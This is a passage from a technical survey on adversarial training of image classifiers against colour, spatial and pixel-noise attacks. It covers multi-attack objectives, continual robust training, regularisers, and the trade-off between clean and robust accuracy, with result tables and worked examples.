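Perceptual training also tests whether the size of the shift matters. On CIFAR-10, the perceptually trained ResNet-50 scored 71.0% under ReColorAdv, higher than the network trained on ReColorAdv at the normal budget. Hsiung and colleagues attacked what appears to be the same network with four colour shifts and rotation, and it scored 17.5%, compared with 44.2% for an undefended one. Good resistance to small recolourings is therefore weak evidence of resistance to large shifts, even after training on a much broader attack than L-infinity noise.

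### Where the linear account stops

Any classifier that withstands every change an L-infinity attack with a budget of 8 can make must also withstand a brightness shift of up to 8, because the shift is one of those changes. Robustness to brightness shifts does not guarantee robustness to L-infinity attacks, because most pixel noise is not a brightness shift.

A deep network can also be robust to brightness changes but fragile to noise, like the linear classifier. The first layer of a convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. If the weights in every filter sum to zero, adding the same amount to all pixels leaves the layer's output unchanged, except near the edges of the picture or where colours reach black or white. The brightness shift then doesn't reach the later layers, but pixel noise still does. Inspecting the first-layer filters of a network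 trained only against brightness changes would show whether training produces filters like these.

The formulas for the size of the effect are less reliable. A linear classifier uses the same weights for every picture, so its score changes linearly with brightness. In a deep network, the effect of each pixel depends on all the others. The pixels' effects might cancel out at the original brightness but not after a large shift, so measurements at the original picture can't predict the effect of a brightness shift of 51. Hsiung and colleagues plotted the loss for selected images as they varied one property at a time across its range. The curves were lower, flatter and smoother for the composite-trained network than for the ordinary and L-infinity-trained ones, which suggests that composite training changes the network's behaviour well away from the original picture.

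Hue shifts fit the linear account less well. A shift that turns a red pixel green lowers its red value and raises its green value, but the same shift turns a blue pixel red and leaves a grey one unchanged. For the model to ignore the shift, its weights would have to cancel along a different direction for each picture. The effects of changing saturation and contrast also depend on the original colours.

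The linear-classifier account is of little use for understanding warping or generator edits. Moving an edge by one pixel can change pixel values along it by nearly their full range while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, and the pattern of changes depends on what the picture shows. The account also does not explain why training on changes to StyleGAN's code protected against warping in Lin and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that these changes often alter an object's shape or position slightly, so the network trains on movements similar to warping.

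## Training on several attack families together or in sequence

Training on one attack family often gives little protection against another, so a defender who needs to resist both recolouring and pixel noise can train on both, applying one of the attacks to each training picture. Composite training instead applies several attacks to the same picture, as do Laidlaw and Feizi's combinations with ReColorAdv.

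Dai et al. (2025) ran the most complete experiment of this kind with a colour attack. One of their networks resisted L2 noise, warping and ReColorAdv about as well as networks trained only on the attack being tested, but it scored about 15 points lower under L-infinity noise than a network trained on that attack.

### Average, worst-case and sampled objectives

If A_i(x) is the picture after the i-th of n attacks, the average objective is

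$$L_{\text{avg}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(F(A_i(x)),\,y\big)$$

and the worst-case objective is

$$L_{\max}=\max_{i}\,L\big(F(A_i(x)),\,y\big)$$

Suppose a picture of a cat has a loss of 0.4 after recolouring, 2.0 after warping and 1.2 after pixel noise. The average objective is 1.2 and trains the network on all three versions, while the worst-case objective is 2.0 and trains it only on the warped version. The most damaging attack can differ between images, so for a picture of a truck the worst-case objective might train the network on the recoloured version instead. The average suits a defender who expects a mixture of attacks, and the worst case suits a defender whose opponent can try every attack on each image.

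Both objectives need a separate search for every attack, so the computation grows with the number of attacks. Sampling avoids this by drawing one attack for each batch. If all three attacks are equally likely, the cat's expected loss is again 1.2, with a third of the searches. A method that Croce and Hein proposed in 2022 draws attacks in proportion to their recent average losses. If those averages were also 0.4, 2.0 and 1.2, the probabilities would be 11%, 56% and 33%, and the cat's expected loss would be 1.56, between the average and the worst case.

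### The cost of resisting two attacks at once

The average and worst-case objectives come from Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. They asked whether one network can resist several attacks as well as separate networks can, but did not test a colour attack.

They first proved that it is sometimes impossible, using an artificial task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature that usually equals the class and many weak features that are only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.02 for class +1 or −0.02 for class −1. Their sum averages 200 or −200, and its sign gives the right class about 98% of the time.

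An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.04 can make every weak feature lean towards the wrong class but can't flip the strong feature. An L1 attack, which limits the sum of all changes, can flip the strong feature with a budget of 2 but can move the sum of the weak ones by only 2. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature to resist the L-infinity attack and on the weak features to resist the L1 attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can have an average error below 50% over the two attacks, which is no better than always giving the same answer. They proved almost the same for L-infinity noise paired with small rotations and shifts, because rotations and shifts can hide the strong feature among the weak ones. *TaFD* extends this idea to semantic attacks in its argument about conflicting training goals.

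The loss in accuracy is smaller on real photographs. On CIFAR-10, separately trained networks scored 71.0% under L-infinity noise with a budget of 4 and 66.2% under L1 noise. A single network that matched both could score at most 66.2% against an attacker who picks the worse attack for each image. Worst-case training reached 61.1% and average training 59.4%. For L-infinity noise and rotations, the limit is 71.0%, and the two methods reached 65.7% and 65.2%. Worst-case training therefore fell about five points short of the limit for each pair of attacks. The networks classified all their training images correctly, so the shortfall appeared only on new images.

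Robustness to two attacks separately did not guarantee robustness to a mixture of them. When Tramèr and Boneh combined a weaker rotation with weaker noise, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

Multi-attack training can also fail by making adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. On MNIST, a network trained on three kinds of Lp noise seemed robust to gradient-based attacks, but its accuracy was only about 50% once Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that do not use gradients. Something similar probably happened when Laidlaw and Feizi added ReColorAdv to their training mixtures.

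### Adding attacks one at a time

A company may already be using an L2-trained classifier when somebody publishes a new colour attack, and retraining on every known attack could take days. Dai et al. study a quicker response called continual robust training. They train a network on one attack for 100 epochs, then fine-tune it for 10 epochs whenever a new attack appears. The fine-tuning can use only the newest attack or also replay the earlier ones, with worst-case training or weighted sampling.

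Fine-tuning on a new attack can erase robustness to earlier ones, which researchers call forgetting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, derived a limit on how far the weights can safely move:

$$\|\Delta\theta\|<\frac{2\,\|\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\|\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here Δθ is the change in the weights, R_avg is the average loss under the old and new attacks, ψ is the angle between the gradients of R_avg and of the new attack's loss, and λ_max is the largest curvature of R_avg. If the gradient of R_avg has length 2, the angle is 60° and the curvature is 4, the weights can move by up to 0.5 before the average loss might rise. The more the two attacks conflict, the larger the angle and the smaller this safe distance. Because the formula assumes small steps, it is more useful for explaining forgetting than for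 predicting it.

### What the regulariser penalises

Dai et al. reduce forgetting by adding a penalty to the loss, both in the initial training and in fine-tuning. The penalty depends on the logits h(x), the scores that the network gives the classes before converting them into probabilities:

$$\lambda\max_{x'\in C(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2$$

C(x) is the set of pictures the attack can produce from x, and λ is usually 0.5. A separate one-step search looks for the picture in C(x) whose logits are furthest from those of x. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 1 and 0 on the original picture and 3, 2 and 2 on the attacked one. The distance is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the penalty adds 1.5 to the loss, even though the model still predicts "cat". TRADES has a similar penalty but compares probabilities instead of logits.

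The motivation is a bound on the difference between the losses under two attacks, A and B, where A has the higher loss:

$$L_A-L_B\le \frac{M}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_A(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2+\max_{x'\in C_B(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x_i)\|_2\Big)+D$$

M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, m is the number of images, and D allows for sampling error. If attack A moves the logits by at most 3 and attack B by at most 1, the logits of the two attacked versions of an image differ by at most 4, and their losses by at most 4M.

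The bound does not guarantee that robustness transfers, because the initial training reduces only the known attack's term and the unknown attack's term may stay large. Two losses can also be close when both are high. Still, when Dai et al. fine-tuned an L2-trained network on spatial attacks, the gap between its clean and worst-case losses rose along with the distances between logits, and both were smaller with the regulariser.

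### Forgetting in a sequence of four attacks

The main experiment used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and introduced L2 noise, spatial warping, L-infinity noise and ReColorAdv in that order. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for networks fine-tuned only on the newest attack. "All four" is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Newest attack | Regulariser | Clean | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | ReColorAdv | All four |
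|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | No | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 1.2 |
| L2 | Yes | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 31.3 |
| Spatial | No | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 5.9 |
| Spatial | Yes | 87.2 | 62.2 | 61.5 | 21.4 | 70.9 | 21.1 |
| L-infinity | No | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 7.7 |
| L-infinity | Yes | 88.7 | 69.2 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 68.6 | 36.6 |
| ReColorAdv | No | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 |
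| ReColorAdv | Yes | 90.5 | 61.6 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 69.3 | 19.2 |

Without the regulariser, fine-tuning on spatial attacks lowers accuracy under L2 noise by 24 points. Fine-tuning on L-infinity noise then lowers accuracy under spatial attacks by 43 points. With the regulariser, these drops shrink to 8 and 14 points.

The regulariser does not protect pixel robustness when the network trains on ReColorAdv. Accuracy under L-infinity noise falls by 14.7 points with the regulariser and 12.0 without it, and accuracy under L2 noise falls by 7.6 points with it and 4.1 without it. Training on recoloured pictures gives little protection against pixel noise, so this stage does little to maintain pixel robustness. The order of the attacks also matters. In a sequence that began with L-infinity noise and spatial attacks, accuracy under L-infinity noise rose by three points when the regularised network trained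 on ReColorAdv.

Replaying earlier attacks prevents most of the forgetting. The next table compares networks trained on all four attacks, from scratch or in sequence. The hours in the table include the initial training.

| Training | Clean | L2 | Spatial | L-infinity | ReColorAdv | All four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, average | 87.8 | 68.6 | 39.6 | 42.0 | 67.9 | 30.4 | 51.6 |
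| From scratch, worst case | 84.3 | 57.6 | 52.3 | 41.7 | 65.1 | 37.4 | 61.1 |
| From scratch, random | 86.3 | 65.9 | 47.8 | 35.0 | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.2 |
| Sequence, worst case | 83.6 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 26.8 |
| Sequence, weighted | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 15.7 |
| Sequence, weighted, regularised | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 26.9 |

With weighted sampling, the regulariser raises accuracy under all four attacks by 5.5 points and clean accuracy by one. It also adds 11 hours of training, mostly in the initial stage. An appendix gives a shorter time for that stage, which would reduce the total from 26.9 hours to about 21. Worst-case fine-tuning without the regulariser does slightly better against all four attacks, but its clean accuracy is four points lower. Adding a new attack, ReColorAdv, also took longer without the regulariser, at 8.5 hours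 compared with 3.4.

The last stage, training on ReColorAdv, barely helped the regularised network with weighted sampling, whose score under that attack rose from 72.2% to 72.4%. The network without the regulariser improved from 62.5% to 68.1%.

### Other orders and datasets

The benefit of the regulariser varies considerably. The table gives accuracy under all four attacks at the end of each sequence. The sequences that start with L-infinity noise continue with spatial attacks, ReColorAdv and L2 noise. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-100 has small images like CIFAR-10's but 100 classes.

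| Data and first attack | Weighted | Weighted, regularised | Worst case | From scratch, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| Imagenette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
| Imagenette, L-infinity | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

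The regulariser clearly helps only when the sequence starts with L2 noise, and even then it makes the result worse on CIFAR-100. Starting with L-infinity noise helps more than adding the regulariser. Worst-case fine-tuning beats the regularised method in five of the six rows. Training from scratch does best on Imagenette and CIFAR-100, so fine-tuning mainly saves time.

### Training on twenty-one attacks

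Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on 21 attacks, including ImageNet-UA's HSV and Texture attacks. Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling, draws one attack per training step. An attack is more likely to be drawn if its own loss has been falling quickly, or if the losses under other attacks fell while it was in use.

The method also gives each attack a bonus of √(2 ln N / N_v), where N is the total number of draws and N_v the number for that attack, so rarely drawn attacks get a larger bonus. After 100 draws, an attack used 4 times has a bonus of 1.52 and one used 25 times has a bonus of 0.61. This keeps the method from dropping an attack after a few bad results.

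The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network that had already trained on L-infinity noise. The times are averages over three datasets.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Three Lp attacks | Eighteen other attacks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 31.1 | 35.9 | 0 |
| Random | 84.6 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 40 |
| Fixed order | 82.9 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 40 |
| Weighted by error | 83.6 | 52.9 | 50.1 | 40 |
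| Average over all attacks | 84.6 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 787 |
| Calibrated sampling | 85.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 40 |

Averaging over all 21 attacks takes twenty times as long as drawing one at random and gives almost the same accuracy. Calibrated sampling does slightly worse than random sampling on the Lp attacks and slightly better on the other 18. Wang and colleagues' weighted average across all 21 is 0.4 points higher for calibrated sampling, which is about the size of the variation between runs.

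Wang and colleagues do not report HSV or Texture separately, so the averages could hide poor results on either. When they added attacks to the training in groups, adding the group containing edge, fog and texture attacks slightly lowered accuracy against two of the other groups.

### Attacks left out of training

Dai et al. also trained CIFAR-10 networks on a single attack and tested them on twelve, including Glitch and Kaleidoscope, which both alter colours. One version replaces the regulariser's search with random pixel noise. The table shows some of the robust accuracies, with the share of images classified correctly under all twelve attacks in the last column.

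| Training | Regulariser | Clean | L-infinity | Spatial | ReColorAdv | Glitch | Kaleidoscope | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | None | 91.1 | 29.4 | 0.8 | 33.7 | 80.3 | 30.1 | 0.1 |
| L2 | Search | 89.6 | 34.2 | 17.4 | 51.0 | 79.7 | 28.8 | 5.9 |
| L-infinity | None | 85.5 | 51.0 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 75.9 | 39.4 | 1.3 |
| L-infinity | Search | 83.2 | 51.5 | 19.5 | 61.0 | 73.6 | 39.9 | 5.5 |
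| L-infinity | Random noise | 78.0 | 40.6 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 67.1 | 38.4 | 8.4 |
| ReColorAdv | None | 93.6 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 77.2 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| ReColorAdv | Search | 94.6 | 5.8 | 32.1 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 24.9 | 2.3 |

The regulariser extends the robustness of Lp-trained networks to ReColorAdv and spatial warping but not to Glitch or Kaleidoscope. Regularised with random noise, an L-infinity-trained network does slightly better under ReColorAdv than an unregularised network trained on that attack, but loses about ten points under L-infinity noise.

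Training on ReColorAdv with the regulariser raises accuracy under spatial warping from zero to 32.1%, a much larger transfer from colour to spatial attacks than in earlier experiments. This training does not help against L-infinity noise. Colour training can give some protection against small L2 noise even without the regulariser, as the network trained this way on ReColorAdv reaches 37.2% accuracy under L2 noise with a budget of 0.5.

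The gains against ReColorAdv and spatial attacks need checking with a longer search, because Dai et al. used 20 steps for both, compared with 200 to 300 in the earlier studies of ReColorAdv. A penalty on changes in the logits may also flatten the gradients that the search relies on. Results vary between tests, and two L2-trained networks without the regulariser scored 44.9% and 33.7% under ReColorAdv.

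All these methods fall far short of general robustness in broader tests. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended networks in *MultiRobustBench* on nine types of attack, including ReColorAdv, at 20 strengths each. Their score, like UAR, gives a network's accuracy under each attack as a percentage of the best any network achieves. The networks did fairly well on average across the attacks, but under the worst attack all 16 did worse than random guessing.

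Wang and colleagues later tested four of their networks on this benchmark, and the networks' average scores ranged from 52 to 62. ReColorAdv was not among the 21 attacks used in training, but they don't report a separate score for it.

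## How much clean accuracy the training costs

Training on recoloured images usually lowers a network's accuracy on unmodified photographs, but by less than training on pixel noise does. Across five experiments, the change in accuracy ranges from a gain of one point to a loss of almost nine. Composite training lowers accuracy more, and training on StyleGAN's edits slightly raises it.

The table shows clean accuracy in per cent, and the last column shows the change in percentage points when the same study trained the same design on pixel noise instead. The ResNet-32 results come from Laidlaw and Feizi, the other ReColorAdv results from Laidlaw and colleagues, and the colour-curve results from Zhao and colleagues. The LSUN results come from Poursaeed and colleagues, the composite results from Hsiung and colleagues, the random-shift results from Hosseini and Poovendran, and the style and texture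 results from Xu and colleagues.

| Training | Network and data | Before | After | Change | Change with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 88.7 | −3.5 | −7.4 |
| ReColorAdv | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 93.4 | −1.4 | −8.0 |
| ReColorAdv | ResNet-50, ImageNet-100 | 89.1 | 90.1 | +1.0 | −7.4 |
| Recolouring | Inception-v3, LSUN | 88.9 | 88.6 | −0.3 | −7.7 |
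| Colour curves | WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 95.85 | 87.24 | −8.6 | −9.2 |
| Random hue and saturation | VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.6 | 89.9 | −3.7 | not tested |
| Composite | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 82.3 | −12.9 | −8.2 |
| Composite | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | 60.0 | −16.1 | −13.7 |
| Composite | WideResNet-34, SVHN | 95.4 | 93.4 | −2.0 | −5.1 |
| Style | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 82.4 | −9.7 | −14.0 |
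| Texture | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 92.1 | 76.9 | −15.2 | −14.0 |
| Generator edits | Inception-v3, LSUN | 88.9 | 89.5 | +0.6 | −7.7 |

Training against recolouring reduced clean accuracy less than training against pixel noise in all five experiments that included both. The difference is wide in four of them, but in the fifth, which used colour curves, it is only 0.6 points and could be due to chance.

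### Why the losses cannot be ranked

Besides the attack, the rows differ in the network, the attack budget and the share of training images that were clean. Training against ReColorAdv alone lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points on one network and 1.4 on another, but raised it on a third. Colour curves allow much larger changes than ReColorAdv. Half of the training images were clean in Laidlaw and Feizi's experiments and in generator-based training, whereas composite training used only attacked images.

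The choice of baseline matters most for composite training. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 95.2%, the L-infinity-trained network that composite training started from scored 87.0%, and the finished network scored 82.3%. Almost two thirds of the loss therefore came before any training on colour attacks. The remaining 4.7 points include the effects of training on rotation and further pixel noise, so they don't measure the accuracy lost to colour training alone.

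A small loss of clean accuracy can also mean that the training achieved little. Laidlaw and Feizi's network trained on recolouring, warping and pixel noise together lost only 3.3 points, but it was just 3.6% accurate under that combined attack.

The smallest changes in the table may be due to chance. With 10,000 test images, an accuracy near 89% has a standard error of about 0.3 points, as large as the loss from recolouring on LSUN. The 0.6-point gain from generator edits would be doubtful on its own, but Poursaeed and colleagues found similar gains in clean accuracy on CelebA-HQ, on CIFAR-10 and in telling cars from cats (from 94.2% to 94.7%). With a different generator, they also trained on edited scenes, which raised a segmentation network's accuracy from 67.9% to 69.1% and an object detector's average precision from 39.0% to 40.2%.

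### Losing a cue that predicts the label

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that a loss of clean accuracy can be unavoidable. An ordinary network uses any feature that helps it predict the label, including those an attacker can easily change. A robust network cannot rely on those easily changed features, so it loses whatever accuracy they provided.

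They prove this for an artificial task with one strong feature and many weak ones, much like the task Tramèr and Boneh later used. In their version, the strong feature equals the class 95% of the time. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 or −0.03 depending on the class, the sign of their mean matches the class more than 99% of the time.

An L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.06 can reverse the weak features but not the strong one. Under this attack, a classifier that relies on the weak features is almost always wrong, while one that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

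More generally, if the strong feature is right with probability p, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95, a classifier that scores 99% on clean inputs can score at most 19% under attack, and one that scores 96% can score at most 76%. Collecting more data does not raise these limits, because they come from the task.

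Tsipras and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a linear classifier that told handwritten fives from sevens. Giving it only the pixels most closely related to the label made it robust without adversarial training. Adding more pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness.

If the same holds for colour, training should lower clean accuracy most where colour provides information about the class that shape does not. Hsiung and colleagues' results fit this. On CIFAR-10, their composite-trained WideResNet-34 scored 1.5 points below the L-infinity-trained one on clean images (83.4% against 84.9%). On SVHN, where a digit's colour is unrelated to which digit it is, the composite-trained network scored 3.1 points higher than the L-infinity-trained one.

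Recent work also suggests that colour is a useful cue. In 2026, Watanabe and colleagues found that random hue shifts in training made a robot arm perform worse on tasks that depended on colour. Kihara and colleagues' ResNet-34, which resists hue rotation without adversarial training, lost 4.2 points of accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, though part of that loss may come from matching a network that had learned only from changes in brightness.

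Laidlaw and Feizi's grayscale networks give a rough measure of how much colour contributes to accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-32 scored 92.2% on CIFAR-10 in colour and 88.3% in grayscale, a difference of 3.9 points. ReColorAdv training lowered the colour network's accuracy by a similar amount, 3.5 points, but this may be a coincidence. The same training also lowered the grayscale network's accuracy by 2.5 points, from 88.3% to 85.8%, even though that network doesn't use colour. ReColorAdv changes lightness as well as colour, and the lightness changes alone reduced the ordinary grayscale network's accuracy under attack to 4.1%, so some of the clean accuracy lost by training on this attack is probably due to lightness.

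There is no equally good measure for larger photographs. Zhao and colleagues found that converting ImageNet-style pictures to grayscale changed 14.9% of an Inception-v3 network's predictions. But that network had not trained on grayscale pictures, and shrinking the pictures from 299 to 224 pixels across changed even more of its predictions, 19.3%. The result shows that the network is sensitive to unfamiliar pictures, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy the network would lose if it learned to work without colour.

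### Larger budgets and smaller training sets

Training against stronger attacks generally lowers clean accuracy more. Tsipras and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as they raised the budget for pixel noise, and Poursaeed and colleagues found that training on weak pixel noise lowered it more with five search steps than with two. In the one recolouring experiment that varied the budget, Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the ReColorAdv budget on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell from 93.4% to 92.0%. The large budget of colour curves may therefore explain part of the 8.6-point drop in clean accuracy from training against them.

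With little training data, adversarial training can raise clean accuracy instead of lowering it. Tsipras and colleagues saw this most clearly on MNIST, where attacked images worked like extra data. The benefit shrank as they added data and eventually became a loss. This might explain why ReColorAdv training helped on ImageNet-100, which has far fewer training pictures per class than CIFAR-10. Nobody has tested this explanation by training on recoloured images from datasets of different sizes.

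### Training on pictures that could be real

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argue in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that robustness and accuracy need not conflict. In their view, the loss of clean accuracy depends on whether the attacked images stay on the data manifold, the set of images that the data source could have produced.

Pixel noise moves an image off the manifold by producing pictures that would never occur in the original data. In a collection of handwritten characters, for example, some background pixels are always black, but noise can turn them grey. Stutz and colleagues also made a dataset of letters from 1,000 fonts, randomly turned, stretched and shifted, for which they knew the manifold exactly. The picture on the manifold nearest to an attacked image was almost always the original. A network that trains on attacked images has to learn patterns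 of noise as well as letters, which makes its task harder.

To stay on the manifold, they changed the input of a generator instead of the pixels, much as Lin and colleagues later did with StyleGAN. Each class had its own generator, to keep an edit from turning a five into a six. If the network misclassifies the result, that is an ordinary error on a picture that could have been in the test set, so training on such pictures should raise clean accuracy.

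Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on the font letters, especially when there were few training images. The benefit was smaller on handwritten characters and faded on pictures of clothing, which the generators imitated less well. Searching for harmful rotations, shifts, shears and changes of scale restored the benefit on both the handwriting and clothing datasets, and worked better than applying the same changes at random.

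Results with StyleGAN support this account. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, where every picture was on the generator's manifold, training on one-step changes to the code raised clean accuracy from 74.7% to 80.8%, while training on pixel noise lowered it to 73.3%. Poursaeed and colleagues found much smaller gains, but they tested on real photographs. The drops in clean accuracy they found with AC-GAN, whose pictures are less realistic, also fit the account.

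For colour attacks, this explanation is hard to distinguish from that of Tsipras and colleagues. On SVHN, a hue shift produces a realistic house number and removes nothing that identifies the digit. On CIFAR-10, it can turn the sky green, which is unrealistic and also removes a colour that helps a network recognise aeroplanes. Both explanations therefore predict that training against hue shifts lowers clean accuracy less on SVHN than on CIFAR-10.

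Training on recoloured images could lower clean accuracy because the model stops using colour as a cue, or because the recoloured images lie outside the data manifold. An experiment on MNIST could separate these two explanations. Its handwritten digits are all in shades of grey, so colour carries no information about the digit, but a bright green digit is far outside the manifold. If training on coloured digits lowered accuracy on the original ones, the loss could not come from giving up a useful colour cue.

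### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Stutz and colleagues object that the attack in the artificial task changes the correct answer, and the example above supports them. After the attack, a typical input from class +1 has a strong feature that favours +1 by 19 to 1, but its 10,000 weak features together favour −1 by about 66 million to 1. Given how the data are generated, the input now belongs to class −1, so a classifier that labels it −1 is correct.

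This weakens the theorem as an argument about photographs, but does not refute it. People decide what a photograph shows, and they still see a cat after slight pixel noise, regardless of the pixel statistics. The objection matters more for colour. If a hue shift makes a lemon look like a lime, any accuracy lost by training on it as a "lemon" is not evidence of a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

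Stutz and colleagues also found that extra data could make up for the lost accuracy. On the font letters, a network trained on pixel noise needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. This suggests that the loss comes from a shortage of data rather than a fixed limit, at least for simple pictures. The finding may not hold for photographs, where colour and texture carry more of the information.

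### Separate normalisation for attacked images

Even training on unrealistic images need not lower clean accuracy if the network processes them separately from clean images. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which separates the two in the batch normalisation layers. These layers subtract each channel's average over the batch and divide by its standard deviation.

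Suppose a channel averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. Batch normalisation therefore turns the clean average of 2 into −0.71 instead of 0, so later layers receive distorted values for both clean and attacked images.

AdvProp gives the network a main and an auxiliary set of normalisation layers, but only one set of all other weights. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), a version of the method that needs less computation, explains that AdvProp searches for adversarial images using the auxiliary set. In training, clean images pass through the main set and attacked images through the auxiliary one. Users drop the auxiliary layers at test time, according to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021).

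AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large network, by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 4.8 points on Stylized-ImageNet. Larger networks gained more. Its main drawback is the computation needed to attack the training images.

On LSUN, Poursaeed and colleagues' ordinary PGD-trained network scored 81.2% on clean images and 56.7% under PGD, while the AdvProp network scored 89.4% and 57.6%. AdvProp therefore appears to avoid the loss of clean accuracy from pixel training altogether, but they do not say which normalisation layers they used under attack. If clean images went through the main layers and attacked images through the auxiliary ones, the two AdvProp scores come from different networks, and a user who cannot tell which images are attacked could not get both.

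Mixing in clean images without separate layers is not enough to prevent a loss of clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues still found a loss with mixed batches, and Laidlaw and Feizi's pixel-trained network lost 7.4 points even though half of its training images were clean. Generator-based training avoids a loss without separate layers, probably because StyleGAN's edited images have statistics similar to those of real photographs.

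Shu and colleagues' AdvBN also used separate normalisation successfully, for changes of style. The papers on ReColorAdv, colour curves and composite training do not report using it. It would be easy to try with colour curves, since training against them lowers clean accuracy the most of the pure colour attacks, but the clean and robust scores would have to come from the same normalisation layers.

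## Whether the model learns to ignore the attacked cue

A network can resist a colour or texture attack and still use the cue that the attack changes. The network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained on small recolourings still seems to benefit from colour. Training on hue shifts from the whole colour wheel should stop a network from relying on particular hues, but the network could still compare hues within a picture. Nobody appears to have measured which cues a texture-trained network uses. Tests of networks trained on pixel noise have given conflicting results on whether they rely less on texture.

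### Three ways to withstand a colour attack

A network can discard the attacked cue, tolerate small changes in it, or rely on relations that the attack doesn't change. For example, a network that converts every picture to grayscale has discarded hue. One that recognises a slightly greener banana but not a blue one only tolerates small changes.

A network could rely on the relations between hues. For example, two pixels might have hues of 20° (orange) and 80° (yellow-green). Shifting both by 100° turns them into 120° (green) and 180° (cyan), which are still 60° apart. A network that uses only this difference gives the same answer at every shift, so it is immune to the attack even though it still uses colour.

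Each colour attack leaves some relation unchanged, at least until values reach the end of their range.

| Attack | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared hue shift | Difference between hues | 20° and 80° become 120° and 180° |
| Saturation factor | Ratio of saturations | 0.2 and 0.4 become 0.26 and 0.52 |
| Brightness shift | Difference between values | 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.5 and 0.7 |
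| Contrast factor | Ratio of values | 0.3 and 0.5 become 0.39 and 0.65 |
| Colour curve | Order of values within a channel | 51 and 153 become 82 and 173 |
| ReColorAdv | Equality of identical colours | 120 and 120 become 133 and 133 |

An attack that shifted the first hue by 100° and the second by 40° would make both 120° and erase the difference between them. Shifting the hues of an object and its background by different amounts would therefore show whether a hue-trained network compares hues or ignores them. The studies of hue training report no such test.

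The distinction matters for the robot model of Watanabe and colleagues (2026), which became worse at choosing between a red and a blue ball after training on random hue shifts. The model may have learned to ignore colour, but a model that used only relative hue would also fail, because it could detect that the balls differ in hue but not which one is red.

### Grayscale networks as a control

Laidlaw and Feizi's two grayscale networks, one with ordinary training and one trained on ReColorAdv, are controls for the colour networks. If ReColorAdv training taught a colour network to ignore colour, it should do about as well as a grayscale network with the same training. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent, with attack success rates in brackets.

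| Input | Training | Clean | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Ordinary | 92.2 | 3.0 (96.7) |
| Grayscale | Ordinary | 88.3 | 4.1 (95.4) |
| Colour | ReColorAdv | 88.7 | 45.8 (48.4) |
| Grayscale | ReColorAdv | 85.8 | 38.9 (54.7) |

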